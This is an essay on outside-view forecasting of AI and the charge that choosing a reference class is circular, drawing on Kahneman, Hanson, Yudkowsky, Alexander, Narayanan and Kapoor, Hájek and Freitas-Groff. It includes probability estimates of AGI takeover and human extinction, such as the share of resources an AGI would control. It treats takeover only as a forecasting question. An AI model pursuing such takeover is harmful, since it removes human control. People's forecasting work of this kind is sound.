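# Defenses of outside-view reasoning about AI against the charge of circularity

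## What an outside view is and how it is applied to AI

An outside view is a forecast based on the record of similar past cases instead of the details of the case at hand. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the method, and people use it for ordinary questions such as how long a project will take. They have also used it to forecast when advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive, how it will affect the economy, and how likely it is to end in catastrophe. Superhuman AI has never arrived before, so forecasters must choose other events to compare it with. Critics say this choice is circular because it already assumes a view of what AI is. Defenders of the method have several replies, which do not all address the same complaint.

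### The curriculum team

The standard example comes from *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), in which Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. In 1976 Kahneman was on a team writing a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year, when the team had made some real progress, he asked each member to write down how many months the team still needed to finish a complete draft. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months.

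He then asked the team's expert in curriculum development to recall other teams that had built a curriculum where none existed before, and how long they had taken to finish from the same stage. The expert replied that about 40% of them had eventually given up. Kahneman and Lovallo record that he could not think of any among the rest that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. The expert also could not name any advantage the present team had over the others, and he thought it slightly below average in resources and potential. Nobody questioned the figures or acted on them. The team carried on and finished about eight years later.

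In a later account, *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman explains why the first estimates were so wrong. The members had extrapolated from the two chapters they had already written, which were easier than the others and were written when their commitment was at its peak. They made no allowance for the divorces, illnesses and quarrels with bureaucracies that later delayed the work. No one could have foreseen any particular one of these, but such troubles are likely in a large project, and the seven to ten years that other teams had needed already included time lost to them. The expert, Seymour Fox, knew those teams' histories but had not connected them with his forecast for this project until Kahneman asked, and his own written estimate had fallen within the optimistic range.

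Kahneman calls the match between the forecast and the eight years the project took "surely a fluke" and denies that it counts as evidence for the method. He claims only that a well-chosen set of past cases shows roughly where the answer lies, and that in this instance it showed the team's own estimates were far off.

### Inside view, reference class, base rate, prior

The team's estimate of 18 to 30 months was an inside view, a forecast based on how the particular case works. *Inside/Outside View*, an entry on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, gives the example of someone who gets 20% of a job done each day. On the inside view, the job will take five days. But if the person recalls finishing every earlier job just before its deadline, and this one is due in 30 days, the outside view is that it will take 30 days.

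A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one being forecast. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay critical of numerical forecasts of AI catastrophe, uses the example of a car insurer, which might take all the drivers in a customer's city as its reference class. The base rate is the share of cases in the class in which the outcome occurred. If 500 of the city's 10,000 drivers had an accident last year, the base rate is 5%.

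A prior is the probability that a forecaster holds before taking the particulars into account. An insurer who knows only the customer's city would use 5%, then adjust that figure on learning more. If drivers who have accidents are twice as likely as other drivers to be under 25, then learning that the customer is 22 doubles the odds of an accident from 1:19 to 2:19, or a probability of about 9.5%. Fox's remark that the team was slightly below average called for a small adjustment of the same kind. Experienced forecasters commonly start with the prior and then adjust for particulars, and *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a training environment for language models that make forecasts, includes the instruction to set the outside view first.

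A base rate differs from a prior even when the two numbers are equal. The 5% describes 10,000 drivers. Using it as a prior for one customer is a decision, and how good that decision is depends on how closely the customer resembles those drivers.

Kahneman and Tversky used the phrase "outside view" in a forecasting sense, but it has since gained other meanings. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* notes, for instance, that people also use it to mean taking account of what other reasoners believe.

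### The reference class problem

Kahneman says his case for the method holds "if the reference class is properly chosen". The curriculum team met this condition easily because Fox could name a set of similar teams and nobody proposed a different one. Often, though, there are several candidate classes. The English logician John Venn pointed out in 1866 that any individual has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes, and that inspecting the individual does not show which class to use.

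The reference class problem is that one case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the data alone do not determine which to use. In an example with death rates like those in Venn's own illustration, 2 in 100 men aged thirty die within a year, as do 10 in 100 residents of India. A thirty-year-old man living in India belongs to both classes, and neither class contains the other. Both rates are correct for their class, but his own risk could be 2%, 10%, or something else, because neither rate is specific to thirty-year-old men living in India.

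The twentieth-century philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That works if someone has compiled the table for thirty-year-old residents. But each further detail shrinks the class, and a class that matches the man in every respect contains only him. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that versions of this problem arise not only for people who think of probabilities as frequencies but also for the rival accounts of probability.

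In *Multitudinous outside views*, a superforecaster (a person with one of the most accurate records in forecasting tournaments) looks for a class of people from which to estimate Kim Jong-un's lifespan. North Korean men have a life expectancy of 68. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Dictators seem a better class than North Korean men or Kim's family, and dictators of small countries better still. The narrowest class is dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Qaddafi died after giving up his nuclear programme, and Kim is its only member.

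### The classes proposed for AI

Superhuman AI is in much the same position as Kim. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* says that there is no reference class for extinction caused by AI, though it grants that this is a matter of degree, since no class is ever clearly the correct one. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) accepts that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work) is in a real sense unprecedented, but he thinks it fits loosely into several classes whose past cases can be counted. Five kinds of reference class recur in the literature.

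- Major technologies are the most familiar class, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, place AI there alongside electricity, the car and the internet, as Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, recounts.
- Alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids, supernovae and biological weapons, form a class of things that people have said could end humanity.
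- Newly capable species, above all humans, supply a record of what happened to other animals when a more intelligent one appeared.
- Past AI forecasts are a class of predictions instead of events, and the forecaster asks how often, and in which direction, people have been wrong about AI before.
- Economic growth modes are long stretches of history with a characteristic rate of growth, so that the question becomes whether AI will begin a new one as farming and industry did.

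The list could be much longer, since Freitas-Groff also counts governments and corporations, present-day AI systems, and consumer products with serious defects. Membership in a class can also change. *Multitudinous outside views*, written by a superforecaster in 2020, suggests that the economist Robin Hanson would probably class AI with supposedly game-changing technologies that had not yet attracted much capital. AI no longer fit that class by 2025, when *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* put the effort going into general AI capabilities at billions of dollars a year and thousands of researchers.

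A forecaster who settles on one of the five still has much to decide. With past forecasts about technology, for example, the correction depends on which forecasts are collected. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) traces predictions of runaway progress back to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction and later concluded that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A forecaster who collects predictions like that one will learn to discount talk of runaway progress. Forecasts of how AI systems would score on standard tests call for the opposite correction, because they have tended to underestimate progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest in which forecasters expected slower progress than occurred.

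### The questions people forecast this way

Outside views have been applied to the question of when advanced AI will arrive. In his report on "semi-informative priors", which Freitas-Groff lists among the reference-class forecasts, Tom Davidson estimates how soon a research field with AI's ambitions would normally reach its goal, given that it has not done so yet. Most published dates come from other methods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews expert surveys, prediction markets and models built on trends in computing power, and finds that the dates have moved earlier under all of them. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than the median of the year before, and that shift is itself part of the record of past AI forecasts.

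The question of when advanced AI will arrive is closely tied to whether progress will come in a sudden jump. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* explicitly takes an outside view on this, arguing that large jumps are rare in fields where many people already work hard on improvement. It reasons that such a field advances on many subproblems, and because these advances come at different times, overall progress moves fairly smoothly. The same reasoning applies to other heavily worked fields, so it can be checked against their history, and researcher Katja Grace's search for past discontinuities supports a low base rate. The paper allows that the base rate may not carry over if a large enough change of paradigm creates a new set of subproblems.

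Forecasters of AI's economic effect compare it with earlier transformations, and the reference class shrinks quickly as they look for a larger effect. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) cites a count of five major technological transformations since 1770. If the question is whether AI will change life as much as the most extreme transformations did, only the agricultural and industrial revolutions remain. David Roodman projects future growth from past growth rates instead of counting revolutions. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts the view that AI continues the pattern of steam, electricity and computing with the view that it breaks from them because AI systems improve themselves in feedback loops.

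Catastrophe is the hardest of these questions for the method, and the main case in the dispute over circularity. One approach starts by setting AI aside and counting past disasters. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* defines a catastrophe as an event that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade. There have been eleven since 1500, a base rate of about 2% a year. If the threshold is raised to 10% of the population, the rate falls to 0.2%. The same post argues that the mere presence of a new technology cannot raise the estimate much, because people have developed many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe in this sense.

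No invention has ever wiped out humanity, so the raw base rate is zero. Few people would take zero as their prior. Freitas-Groff therefore starts from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which is equivalent to counting half an extinction and half a survival before looking at any data. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance that the next one causes extinction is 0.5/(*n* + 1), or about 1% when *n* is 50. Grouping inventions into categories leaves fewer trials and so gives a higher estimate. He acknowledges that the result depends heavily on the starting distribution and that his list of threatening inventions is subjective.

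His other classes need different arithmetic, and their fifty-year figures differ widely.

| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff estimates | Lowest and highest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats | Chance that the threat causes human extinction | 0 to 0.056% |
| Present-day AI systems | Chance that one kills everybody, extrapolated from recorded incidents | 0 to 0.104% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance of extinction, given none so far | 0.61% to 6.33% |
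| Newly capable species | Share of other species that die out because of it | 0 to 67% |

Freitas-Groff's prior for human extinction caused by AGI by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interprets and combines the classes. His separate estimate of the share of humanity's present resources that AGI would come to control ranges from 5% to 60%. The highest figure in the species row is more than a thousand times the highest in the row for known threats, and most of the species figures come from a single case, the spread of humans. He remarks that the more forecasters anchor on what humans did to other animals, the more worried about AI they should be.

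## The charge that choosing a reference class assumes the answer

If one reference class implies a chance of extinction near zero and another implies a chance above one half, choosing between them settles most of the forecast. Critics of outside views about AI have objected to this since at least 2005, on different grounds. Some say that choosing a class requires a prior belief about AI, and others that the history adds nothing to that belief. The harshest critics say that forecasters look for a class that gives the answer they already wanted.

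### The exchange of 2005

In October 2005 Robin Hanson wrote to extropy-chat, a mailing list for people interested in future technology, about Kahneman and Lovallo's work on the inside and outside views. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine how an innovation will come about and neglect how long similar innovations took.

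Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, replied that no past situation is similar enough to AI to permit an outside view. Yudkowsky (2005) held that the method needs data that are nearly independent and identically distributed, meaning that the past cases and the new one behave like repeated throws of the same die. He called anything looser an analogy, and said people tend to choose their analogies after deciding what the result should be. He concluded that there is no outside view of when AI will arrive.

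Hanson answered that Kahneman and Lovallo had set no such requirement. He proposed a reference class of all cases in which someone predicted an event and said that nothing else was similar to it. A researcher could count how many of these predictions came true and record how long they took. Hanson thought this would give a useful estimate even to someone who knew nothing else about the event.

Yudkowsky considered this proposal an example of the fault. He argued that Hanson must have had a good idea of what the data would look like when he thought of the class, and could as easily have chosen predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. Nobody had compiled a list of the cases either. Anyone compiling one would have to decide which predictions counted, and Yudkowsky expected that a person who wanted to show that such predictions fail would mostly remember the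 failures. The curriculum team had faced neither difficulty, because its class was obvious and an expert could say what had happened the last dozen times people tried much the same thing.

Yudkowsky refused to say what makes a reference class obvious because, he argued, each criterion would give a biased person one more thing to argue about. But without stated criteria, a critic can call any class non-obvious when he dislikes the forecast it produces, which is the same freedom Yudkowsky wanted to deny to forecasters. He later proposed a rule based on how similar the past cases are to one another and to the new one.

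In his last reply, Hanson granted that throwing out cases because of which way they would push the result may bias it, but he denied that this was a reason to give up. He wrote that a forecaster can analyse any dataset statistically, and that inside views are so often bad that even a crude outside view is typically a big improvement. Both men therefore accepted that choosing data to get a particular answer is a fault. They disagreed about how hard it is to avoid when no reference class is obvious, and neither offered evidence of how often forecasters do it.

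### Reference class tennis

Four years later the pseudonymous taw (2009), a defender of the method, raised the problem on LessWrong in *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*. Taw noted that the problem disappears only if people agree on the classes in advance, which they can reasonably do for the cost of public projects, the method's original use. Taw asked whether the problem was fatal for everything else. One commenter on the post imagined meeting a bear. Most land mammals are not dangerous and most carnivorous predators are, so the bear is probably harmless or probably dangerous depending on the class. The commenter added that with enough thought one could find a class for any conclusion.

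Yudkowsky calls the resulting kind of dispute "reference class tennis". Each side answers the other's class with one of its own, and nothing settles which class is right. In January 2010 taw argued that belief in a technological singularity, a runaway improvement of AI, belongs with beliefs in the coming of a new world, and that such beliefs have never been right. Yudkowsky replied in a comment that outside views work well for predicting when people will finish their Christmas shopping, but that for a forecast twenty years ahead, choosing one class out of a hundred is "assuming your conclusion, whatever it may be". His objection therefore applies as much to a class that predicts catastrophe as to one that predicts nothing will happen.

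Soon afterwards Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, set out three classes for self-improving AI:

- taw's class of beliefs in a new world, which implies that nothing much will happen.
- Hanson's class of growth modes (animal brains, human hunters, farming and industry), from which Hanson extrapolated a new mode with a doubling time of one to two weeks.
- Yudkowsky's own class of changes in what does the designing, whose two earlier members are the origin of life and the arrival of human design alongside evolution. It implies that people who expect things to go on roughly as before will look absurdly cautious.

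Yudkowsky then imagined how people would describe the outcome afterward. If one AI improved itself rapidly and left everything else behind, they would say AI was like the origin of life. If the whole economy sped up, they would compare it to the invention of agriculture, and if nothing happened, to the apocalypse predicted in the Book of Daniel. He argued that nobody has a measure of similarity that picks the right reference class before the event. He preferred to reason about causes and accept vague predictions, though he did not show that causal reasoning about AI had a better record.

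Hanson thought the post unfair to him. He wrote in the comments that he had argued about the singularity at length and had never claimed that a projection from earlier growth modes was all there was to say. A more careful version of the charge came up in a side dispute about aliens. Hanson took earlier contacts between peoples as the obvious reference class for contact with aliens. A commenter asked why extrapolating a trend wasn't the obvious method instead. Contacts had grown more peaceful as the parties' technology advanced, the commenter said, and if that trend held, aliens would be extremely peaceful. The commenter argued that people in such cases search selectively for a class that supports a conclusion they have already reached, at best from an inside view and at worst from wishful thinking.

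That remark contains two separate accusations. The first is that the forecaster reached a conclusion through an honest inside view but presented the reasons for it as historical evidence. The second is that the forecaster started from a wish and had no reasons for the conclusion.

### Rates of 0% and 100%

The best-known illustration of the charge is a pair of base rates from Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Alexander, 2023) responds to the economist Tyler Cowen, whom Alexander accuses of treating uncertainty about AI as a reason to expect safety. Someone could defend Cowen by saying that things rarely kill humanity, so the estimate should start very low. Alexander grants that this argument could be given a base rate of about 0%, since there have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none has killed humanity.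 But he adds that a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier one about a dozen times, as *Homo erectus* succeeded *Homo habilis*, and wiped it out each time, which gives a base rate of about 100%.

Alexander gives no source for either count, and the second is loose, because early humans did not build their successors and a species can disappear by evolving into the next one or by slowly losing out to it. The pair still supports his argument, because a reader who rejects the second class must explain what is wrong with it, and that explanation will be about AI and evolution instead of base rates. Alexander concludes that using base rates is just as hard as thinking about the question any other way, since it takes arguments to show that one base rate is better than another, and he complains that Cowen supplied no such arguments.

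Alexander's position is milder than Yudkowsky's. He allows that someone could supply the arguments, and he relies on base rates himself when nobody disputes the reference class. For example, he suspects that a drug does not cure cancer if there is no evidence that it does, because most things do not.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to policy by base rate

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, uses the charge to argue against basing policy on such forecasts. It arranges forecasts by how closely the process behind the predicted event resembles the process behind past events. Coin tosses are at one end, because past tosses are a highly reliable guide to future ones. An estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data chosen, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events are further along.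 The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has said that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion, and he defends the use of reference classes even for such events. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction caused by AI is far less like any past event than a Greek exit would be.

They go through the reference classes that people have tried, including animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. They object that none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it. In practice, they say, analysts choose a class by intuition. They add that a forecaster's good record in other areas does not solve this problem. If someone who had correctly predicted many elections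 announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe it, because elections are too unlike alien landings for the skill to carry over.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when a state limits people's freedom, it owes them a justification they could not reasonably reject, and they do not think a probability based on an analyst's intuition can provide one. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They describe their objection as empirical. They do not claim that probabilities for unique events are meaningless, and they approve of forecasting nearer milestones, such as AI's economic effects.

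One reader of the essay asked whether anybody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary if nobody can estimate the risk. The essay's notes put the burden of evidence on those who want restrictions. That is a principle about the use of state power, and a reader can accept it without thinking that a low estimate of the risk is better founded than a high one. Narayanan and Kapoor also need some judgments of similarity. They accept that past technical breakthroughs offer qualitative insight, and they class AI with earlier major technologies. But they deny that such a comparison can yield a number that justifies policy.

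### The charge in numbered premises

These critics share a line of argument that one can write out as follows.

1. AI belongs to many reference classes, and their base rates for the outcome in question differ widely.
2. The records of those classes do not determine which class to use.
3. So a forecaster has to choose with the help of some prior belief about what AI is like.
4. That belief fixes the forecast by itself, or very nearly.
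5. So the base rate adds no support to the forecast.

The weakest form of the charge, called dependence here, ends at line 3. It claims only that choosing a class uses some prior belief about AI. This is hard to deny, but the method ordinarily depends on prior beliefs, since the reference class problem is not peculiar to AI. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) separates two versions of that problem. The metaphysical version is a problem for anyone who thinks that each event has one true probability. The epistemic version is about how to choose a class. The paper accepts that different mortality tables give different ratios but argues that the reference class problem is not actually a problem. A critic who has established only dependence still needs a reason to call it a fault.

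Members of the curriculum team, for example, had to believe that their project was like earlier curriculum projects before they could learn anything from Fox's figures. That belief did not specify how many years the project would take, so the record of earlier projects could still contradict their expectations.

The middle form of the charge, redundancy, adds lines 4 and 5. It is the claim that the base rate contributes no information beyond the belief used to choose the class. This would be a fault, because the method is meant to correct a forecaster's beliefs with a record of what happened. Anyone who doubted the belief would have no more reason to accept the forecast after seeing the base rate than before.

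Answer-driven selection is the strongest form of the charge. It replaces the fourth line with the claim that the forecaster had a rough idea of the answer each class would produce and picked one because of its answer. The psychologist Raymond Nickerson distinguishes weighing evidence impartially from building a case for a conclusion already drawn. Someone building a case gathers evidence that supports the conclusion and neglects to look for evidence against it.

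A biased search for a reference class need not involve dishonesty. *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation*, a LessWrong essay, compares such searches to house-hunting, in which the buyer looks at one house after another until deciding to stop, and suggests that a hidden motive can affect when the search ends. A forecaster who tries several classes and stops at the first with a base rate they like may sincerely report that it seemed the best of those considered.

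A reference class can be chosen for its answer without being redundant, and vice versa. For the thirty-year-old man living in India, one table gives a death rate of 2 in 100 and the other gives 10 in 100. An insurer who uses the second table because it justifies a higher premium has chosen the class for its answer. But the 10% still comes from a count of deaths, and the insurer could not have got 40% from either table. In the opposite case, a forecaster might conclude after long and honest thought that AI is a successor species, and so adopt Alexander's 100%. The class would then be redundant, because the forecast would rest entirely on the thinking that led to it.

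### When the answer equals the weight

A little arithmetic shows when redundancy sets in. Suppose a forecaster does not commit to one class but spreads belief over several. Let *w*ᵢ be the strength of the belief that AI belongs with class *i*, with the weights adding up to 1, and let *r*ᵢ be the base rate in that class. The forecast is then

P(outcome) = Σ *w*ᵢ × *r*ᵢ

The forecaster multiplies each base rate by its weight and adds the results. This formula follows from the rules of probability if AI belongs with exactly one of the listed classes and the outcome is as likely for AI as it was for past members of whichever class it belongs with.

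In Alexander's example there are two classes. Let *w* be the weight on successor species, whose rate is 1, so that the weight on major inventions, whose rate is 0, is 1 − *w*. Then

P(extinction) = (1 − *w*) × 0 + *w* × 1 = *w*

In this extreme case, the estimated chance of extinction equals *w*, the weight given to the successor-species class. Someone who is 20% confident that AI belongs in that class gets a 20% chance of extinction, and someone who is 90% confident gets 90%. The records of the hundred inventions and the dozen species can't narrow this disagreement. They show which class is deadly, but both people knew that before they chose their weights, so the whole dispute is about *w*.

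Real records seldom justify rates of exactly 0 or 1, but correcting for this changes little. Freitas-Groff adds half a case to each side of the count, which turns 0 in 100 into about 0.5% and 12 in 12 into about 96%. The table compares forecasts from those rates with forecasts for the man in India, assuming his true risk is one of the two published figures.

| Weight on the class with the higher rate | Alexander's classes, rates of 0 and 100% | The same, rates of 0.5% and 96% | The man in India, rates of 2% and 10% |
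|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5.3% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 20% | 19.6% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 48.3% | 6% |
| 90% | 90% | 86.6% | 9.2% |

People who disagree completely about how to classify the man must still put his risk between 2% and 10%, so the tables rule out most possible guesses. Alexander's classes allow any forecast from 0 to 100%. With two classes, shifting the weight by ten percentage points shifts the forecast by a tenth of the gap between their rates. Redundancy therefore grows with the gap between the candidate classes' records, from slight when they agree to nearly complete when they are opposite.

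Narayanan and Kapoor instead doubt that AI belongs with any of the listed classes. In the arithmetic, this amounts to putting a large weight on an extra class, "none of these", whose base rate nobody knows. If that class gets a weight of 60% and the listed classes together contribute one percentage point to the forecast, the total could be anywhere from 1% to 61%, depending on the unknown rate. Their remark that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree can naturally be read as a claim about the size of this weight. For car insurance it is small enough to ignore, while for AI extinction they think "none of these" gets nearly all the weight.

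### How the charge differs from begging the question

In logic, an argument begs the question when one of its premises is the conclusion, or is something nobody would accept without already accepting the conclusion. Yudkowsky's phrase about assuming the conclusion suggests this fallacy, but none of the three forms of the charge quite matches it.

The claim that AI is a major invention does not depend on the claim that AI will not kill everyone, since a person could believe the first while having no idea about the second. The argument uses the record of past inventions to get from one to the other.

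Redundancy comes closer to begging the question. Even in the extreme case, though, "AI belongs with successor species" is a claim about what AI is, while "AI will kill everyone" is a claim about what will happen. The two get the same probability only because the class has a base rate of 100%. If half the earlier species had survived their successors, the same belief about AI would give half the probability of extinction, whereas a question-begging argument is circular whatever the data show. Redundancy does beg the question in one case, when opponents would place AI with successor species only if they were already convinced that it would kill everyone. Offering them that class as a reason then assumes the conclusion they dispute.

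Choosing a reference class for the answer it gives is a fault in how someone arrived at an argument, but the argument itself may not be circular, and the class may even be the right one. The forecast does, however, lose its value as evidence to other people. If a forecaster would have produced a class with a low base rate whether or not AI was dangerous, learning that he produced one should not change anybody's mind. The wide range of published figures makes this kind of selection easy. Freitas-Groff's classes alone run from 0 to 67%, so a person who wants almost any answer below two-thirds could find a set of classes and weights to support it.

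### What a defense must show

The three forms of the charge object to different things, so a reply that answers one may not answer the others. To answer the charge of dependence, a defender only has to show that relying on a prior judgment of similarity is harmless in itself, for instance because forecasts that nobody calls circular also rely on one. But that reply doesn't address Alexander's two classes, where the problem is that the judgment of similarity determines the entire answer.

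To answer the charge of redundancy, a defender has to show that the record of past cases makes a difference to the forecast. The defender could show that the plausible classes have base rates close enough together to exclude some forecasts that people hold. Another option is to support the weights given to the classes with evidence that someone can check without first deciding how AI will turn out. A person might then accept the weights and find the resulting forecast surprising, as the curriculum team did.

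To answer the charge that the forecaster chose a class for the answer it gives, a defender needs grounds for thinking that the forecaster would have used the same class if its base rate had been very different. The forecaster's sincerity isn't enough, because a hidden motive can lead someone to stop searching for classes early without noticing. The defender has such grounds if the forecaster chose the class before learning the rate or followed a rule that doesn't mention the rate. For AI, choosing the class before learning the rate is hard, because everyone who proposes major inventions as the class already knows that none of them has killed humanity.

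## The reply that every forecast rests on judgments of similarity

Defenders of outside views can grant that choosing a reference class depends on some prior belief about AI but deny that this is a fault. They argue that people who forecast without reference classes rely on similar judgments, so the charge applies to everyone. The general argument comes from the philosopher Alan Hájek's 2007 paper on the reference class problem.

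### Hájek's argument

Philosophers had usually treated the reference class problem as an objection to frequentism, the view that an outcome's probability is the share of cases in a class where it occurs. Hájek argued that each of the main rival accounts of probability faces its own version of the problem.

The classical account of probability, which goes back to Laplace, divides the possibilities into equally possible cases and counts the favourable ones. The answer depends on how one divides them. In a puzzle that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen made well known, a factory produces cubes with edges of up to one foot, and nobody knows anything else about them. The chance that the next cube has an edge of half a foot or less is 1/2 if all lengths are equally likely, 1/4 if all face areas are, and 1/8 if all volumes are.

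On the logical account, which Rudolf Carnap developed, a probability measures how strongly a body of evidence supports a hypothesis. That support depends on which evidence is included and on the language used to describe it. On the propensity account, a probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. Karl Popper had repeatable set-ups in mind, and the thirty-year-old man living in India is an instance of many such set-ups.

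Subjectivists take a probability to be a person's degree of belief. The least demanding version of their view asks only that someone's beliefs obey the rules of probability, so a person could put the man's risk at 2%, 10% or 90%. Hájek agreed that this version has no reference class problem, but objected that it doesn't explain why anyone should be guided by such a number. A subjectivist can fix this by requiring beliefs to match known frequencies, but must then say which class the frequencies should come from. Hájek called the accounts that avoid the problem "no-theory" theories and concluded that any account informative enough to guide a decision has to face it.

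Hájek's own remedy was to treat conditional probability as basic. There is one probability of death given that the man is thirty and another given that he lives in India, but no further "true" probability. This removes the puzzle about which figure is the real one, though Hájek conceded that it leaves the practical problem of which figure an insurer should use. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) accepts his result and argues that the real difficulty is working out which objective considerations ought to constrain a person's degrees of belief.

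Statistics can help with the practical problem when there are many cases. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that someone who predicts many individual probabilities at once can use purely statistical tools to reduce the problem, although the same tools can't solve it for any one individual. They can therefore help an insurer with ten thousand drivers, but they are little use to someone forecasting whether AI will cause a catastrophe, who has one case.

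Hájek's argument also applies to critics who prefer to reason about causes, as Yudkowsky said in 2010 that he did. Suppose someone predicts that an AI able to redesign itself will improve very quickly. The prediction depends on how much each improvement helps with the next, and the evidence for that must come from other things that people, or evolution, have improved. The forecaster must therefore decide which of those are enough like AI to learn from. Without such evidence, the prediction is a bare degree of belief, which Hájek thought could not guide anyone.

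### Samples from the same bag

In a 2021 online discussion of how people use the term "outside view", Yudkowsky repeated his 2005 demand for closely similar cases. He wrote that in all the experiments where outside views had done well, people were drawing a new sample from the same bag as the earlier ones, as when someone predicts from past years how late this year's Christmas presents will be. He did not accept cases that came from "arguably the same bag".

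Another commenter doubted that this was a difference in kind. If a statistician hides one of ten years at random and predicts it from the other nine, the hidden year certainly comes from the same set as the rest. But someone forecasting next year's shopping is predicting a year outside the set, and the commenter said that treating 2021 as another draw from the years 2011 to 2020 is still a judgment call. The forecaster also has to decide whether to count the last ten years, all the years since reaching adulthood, or a whole lifetime. The commenter added that this call is much easier than the one about when advanced AI will arrive.

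The commenter is right that no sharp line separates the two cases, but a difference of degree can still be very large. A shopper might have been late in eight of the last ten years and in fifteen of the twenty years since turning eighteen. The first period gives an 80% chance of being late and the second gives 75%, so a bad choice between them changes the forecast by only five percentage points. With Alexander's two classes, the same kind of choice moves the forecast from 0 to 100%. Yudkowsky can therefore give up his claim that the cases differ in kind and keep most of his objection.

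The two also disagreed about bias. The commenter granted that careless outside views are very vulnerable to motivated reasoning but thought other methods were, on balance, at least as vulnerable. Neither cited a comparison of how often each method leads to motivated reasoning.

### Models produce reference classes

David Manheim, the superforecaster who looked for a reference class for Kim Jong-un, wrote in *Multitudinous outside views* that "models induce reference classes". He meant that a forecaster's understanding of how something works determines which past cases look similar to it. A demographer and a political scientist would compare Kim with different people because they have different ideas about what ends a dictator's life.

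Manheim's main example is forecasting the price of Tesla shares six months ahead. In the previous year the price had been between $200 and $1,000 for 90% of the time, but it had since reached $1,800, so that record was a poor guide. The record of all shares, or of all car makers' shares, would have been a worse one. Shares that had gone up ninefold in a year were too few and too unlike Tesla. Manheim turned instead to the prices of options, which give the right to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price. These prices reflect how far traders expect the share to move.

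Manheim added in the comments that the exact choice of comparison shares matters much less if a forecaster models a share price as a random walk, in which past movements don't help to predict the next one. The forecaster then uses history mainly to learn how much prices move, and their past level matters little. He recalled using options prices in a forecasting tournament and scoring far better on share-price questions than superforecasters who had built their own models from historical prices, though he gave no figures.

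This example shows how a class can depend on a prior belief without being redundant. A forecaster who is sure of the random-walk model knows to look at volatility, but still has to look up how volatile Tesla is and may be surprised by the number. Similarly, a person who believes that AI is a technology like electricity may not know how many years firms will need to adopt it, and can learn something from how long they took to adopt electricity. But if a person believes that AI is a successor species, and that successor species always wipe out their predecessors, those beliefs already imply the forecast, and looking up past cases would add nothing to it.

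A model also has to be right, and Manheim admitted that this is often clear only afterwards. In March 2020 a forecaster might have compared COVID-19 with the new infectious diseases of the previous decade. Looking back, Manheim thought the best reference class was diseases whose spread depends on control measures, but identifying it required an epidemiological model. He asked how anyone could have known this in advance and did not claim to have an answer. He expected a dozen researchers to produce at least a dozen reference classes for AI.

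Hájek, the commenter and Manheim together give a good answer to the charge of dependence. If relying on a prior judgment of similarity disqualified a forecast, it would also disqualify mortality tables, forecasts about Christmas shopping, and the causal reasoning that critics prefer. But this reply can't show that any outside view of AI is informative, because a forecast can rest on a judgment of similarity and still be useless, as with Yudkowsky's mock class of predictions made by people whose names end in N.

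### "AI is different" as a premise

Some people think the critics of outside-view reasoning have more to explain than its defenders. In 2026 one sceptic about AI catastrophe argued that the case for expecting catastrophe rests on the untested premise that AI is different in kind from everything before it. When someone cites a historical record that suggests the risk is low, the usual answer is that a sufficiently intelligent system would be an exception. The sceptic argued that this answer comes from a concept of intelligence, since no such system has ever been observed.

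The sceptic described three ways in which the premise escapes evidence:

- The forecast is about superintelligence, which lies outside every sample.
- Enough intelligence is supposed to overcome any obstacle that history suggests.
- The future system is so loosely specified that it can differ from past cases in whatever respect the argument needs.

The sceptic said this was why some people put the risk at 1% and others at 50% even though they agreed on the facts. The sceptic also argued that historians with full archives still can't agree on what ended slavery, or on how much the internet added to economic output, so armchair predictions about an unprecedented system should do worse.

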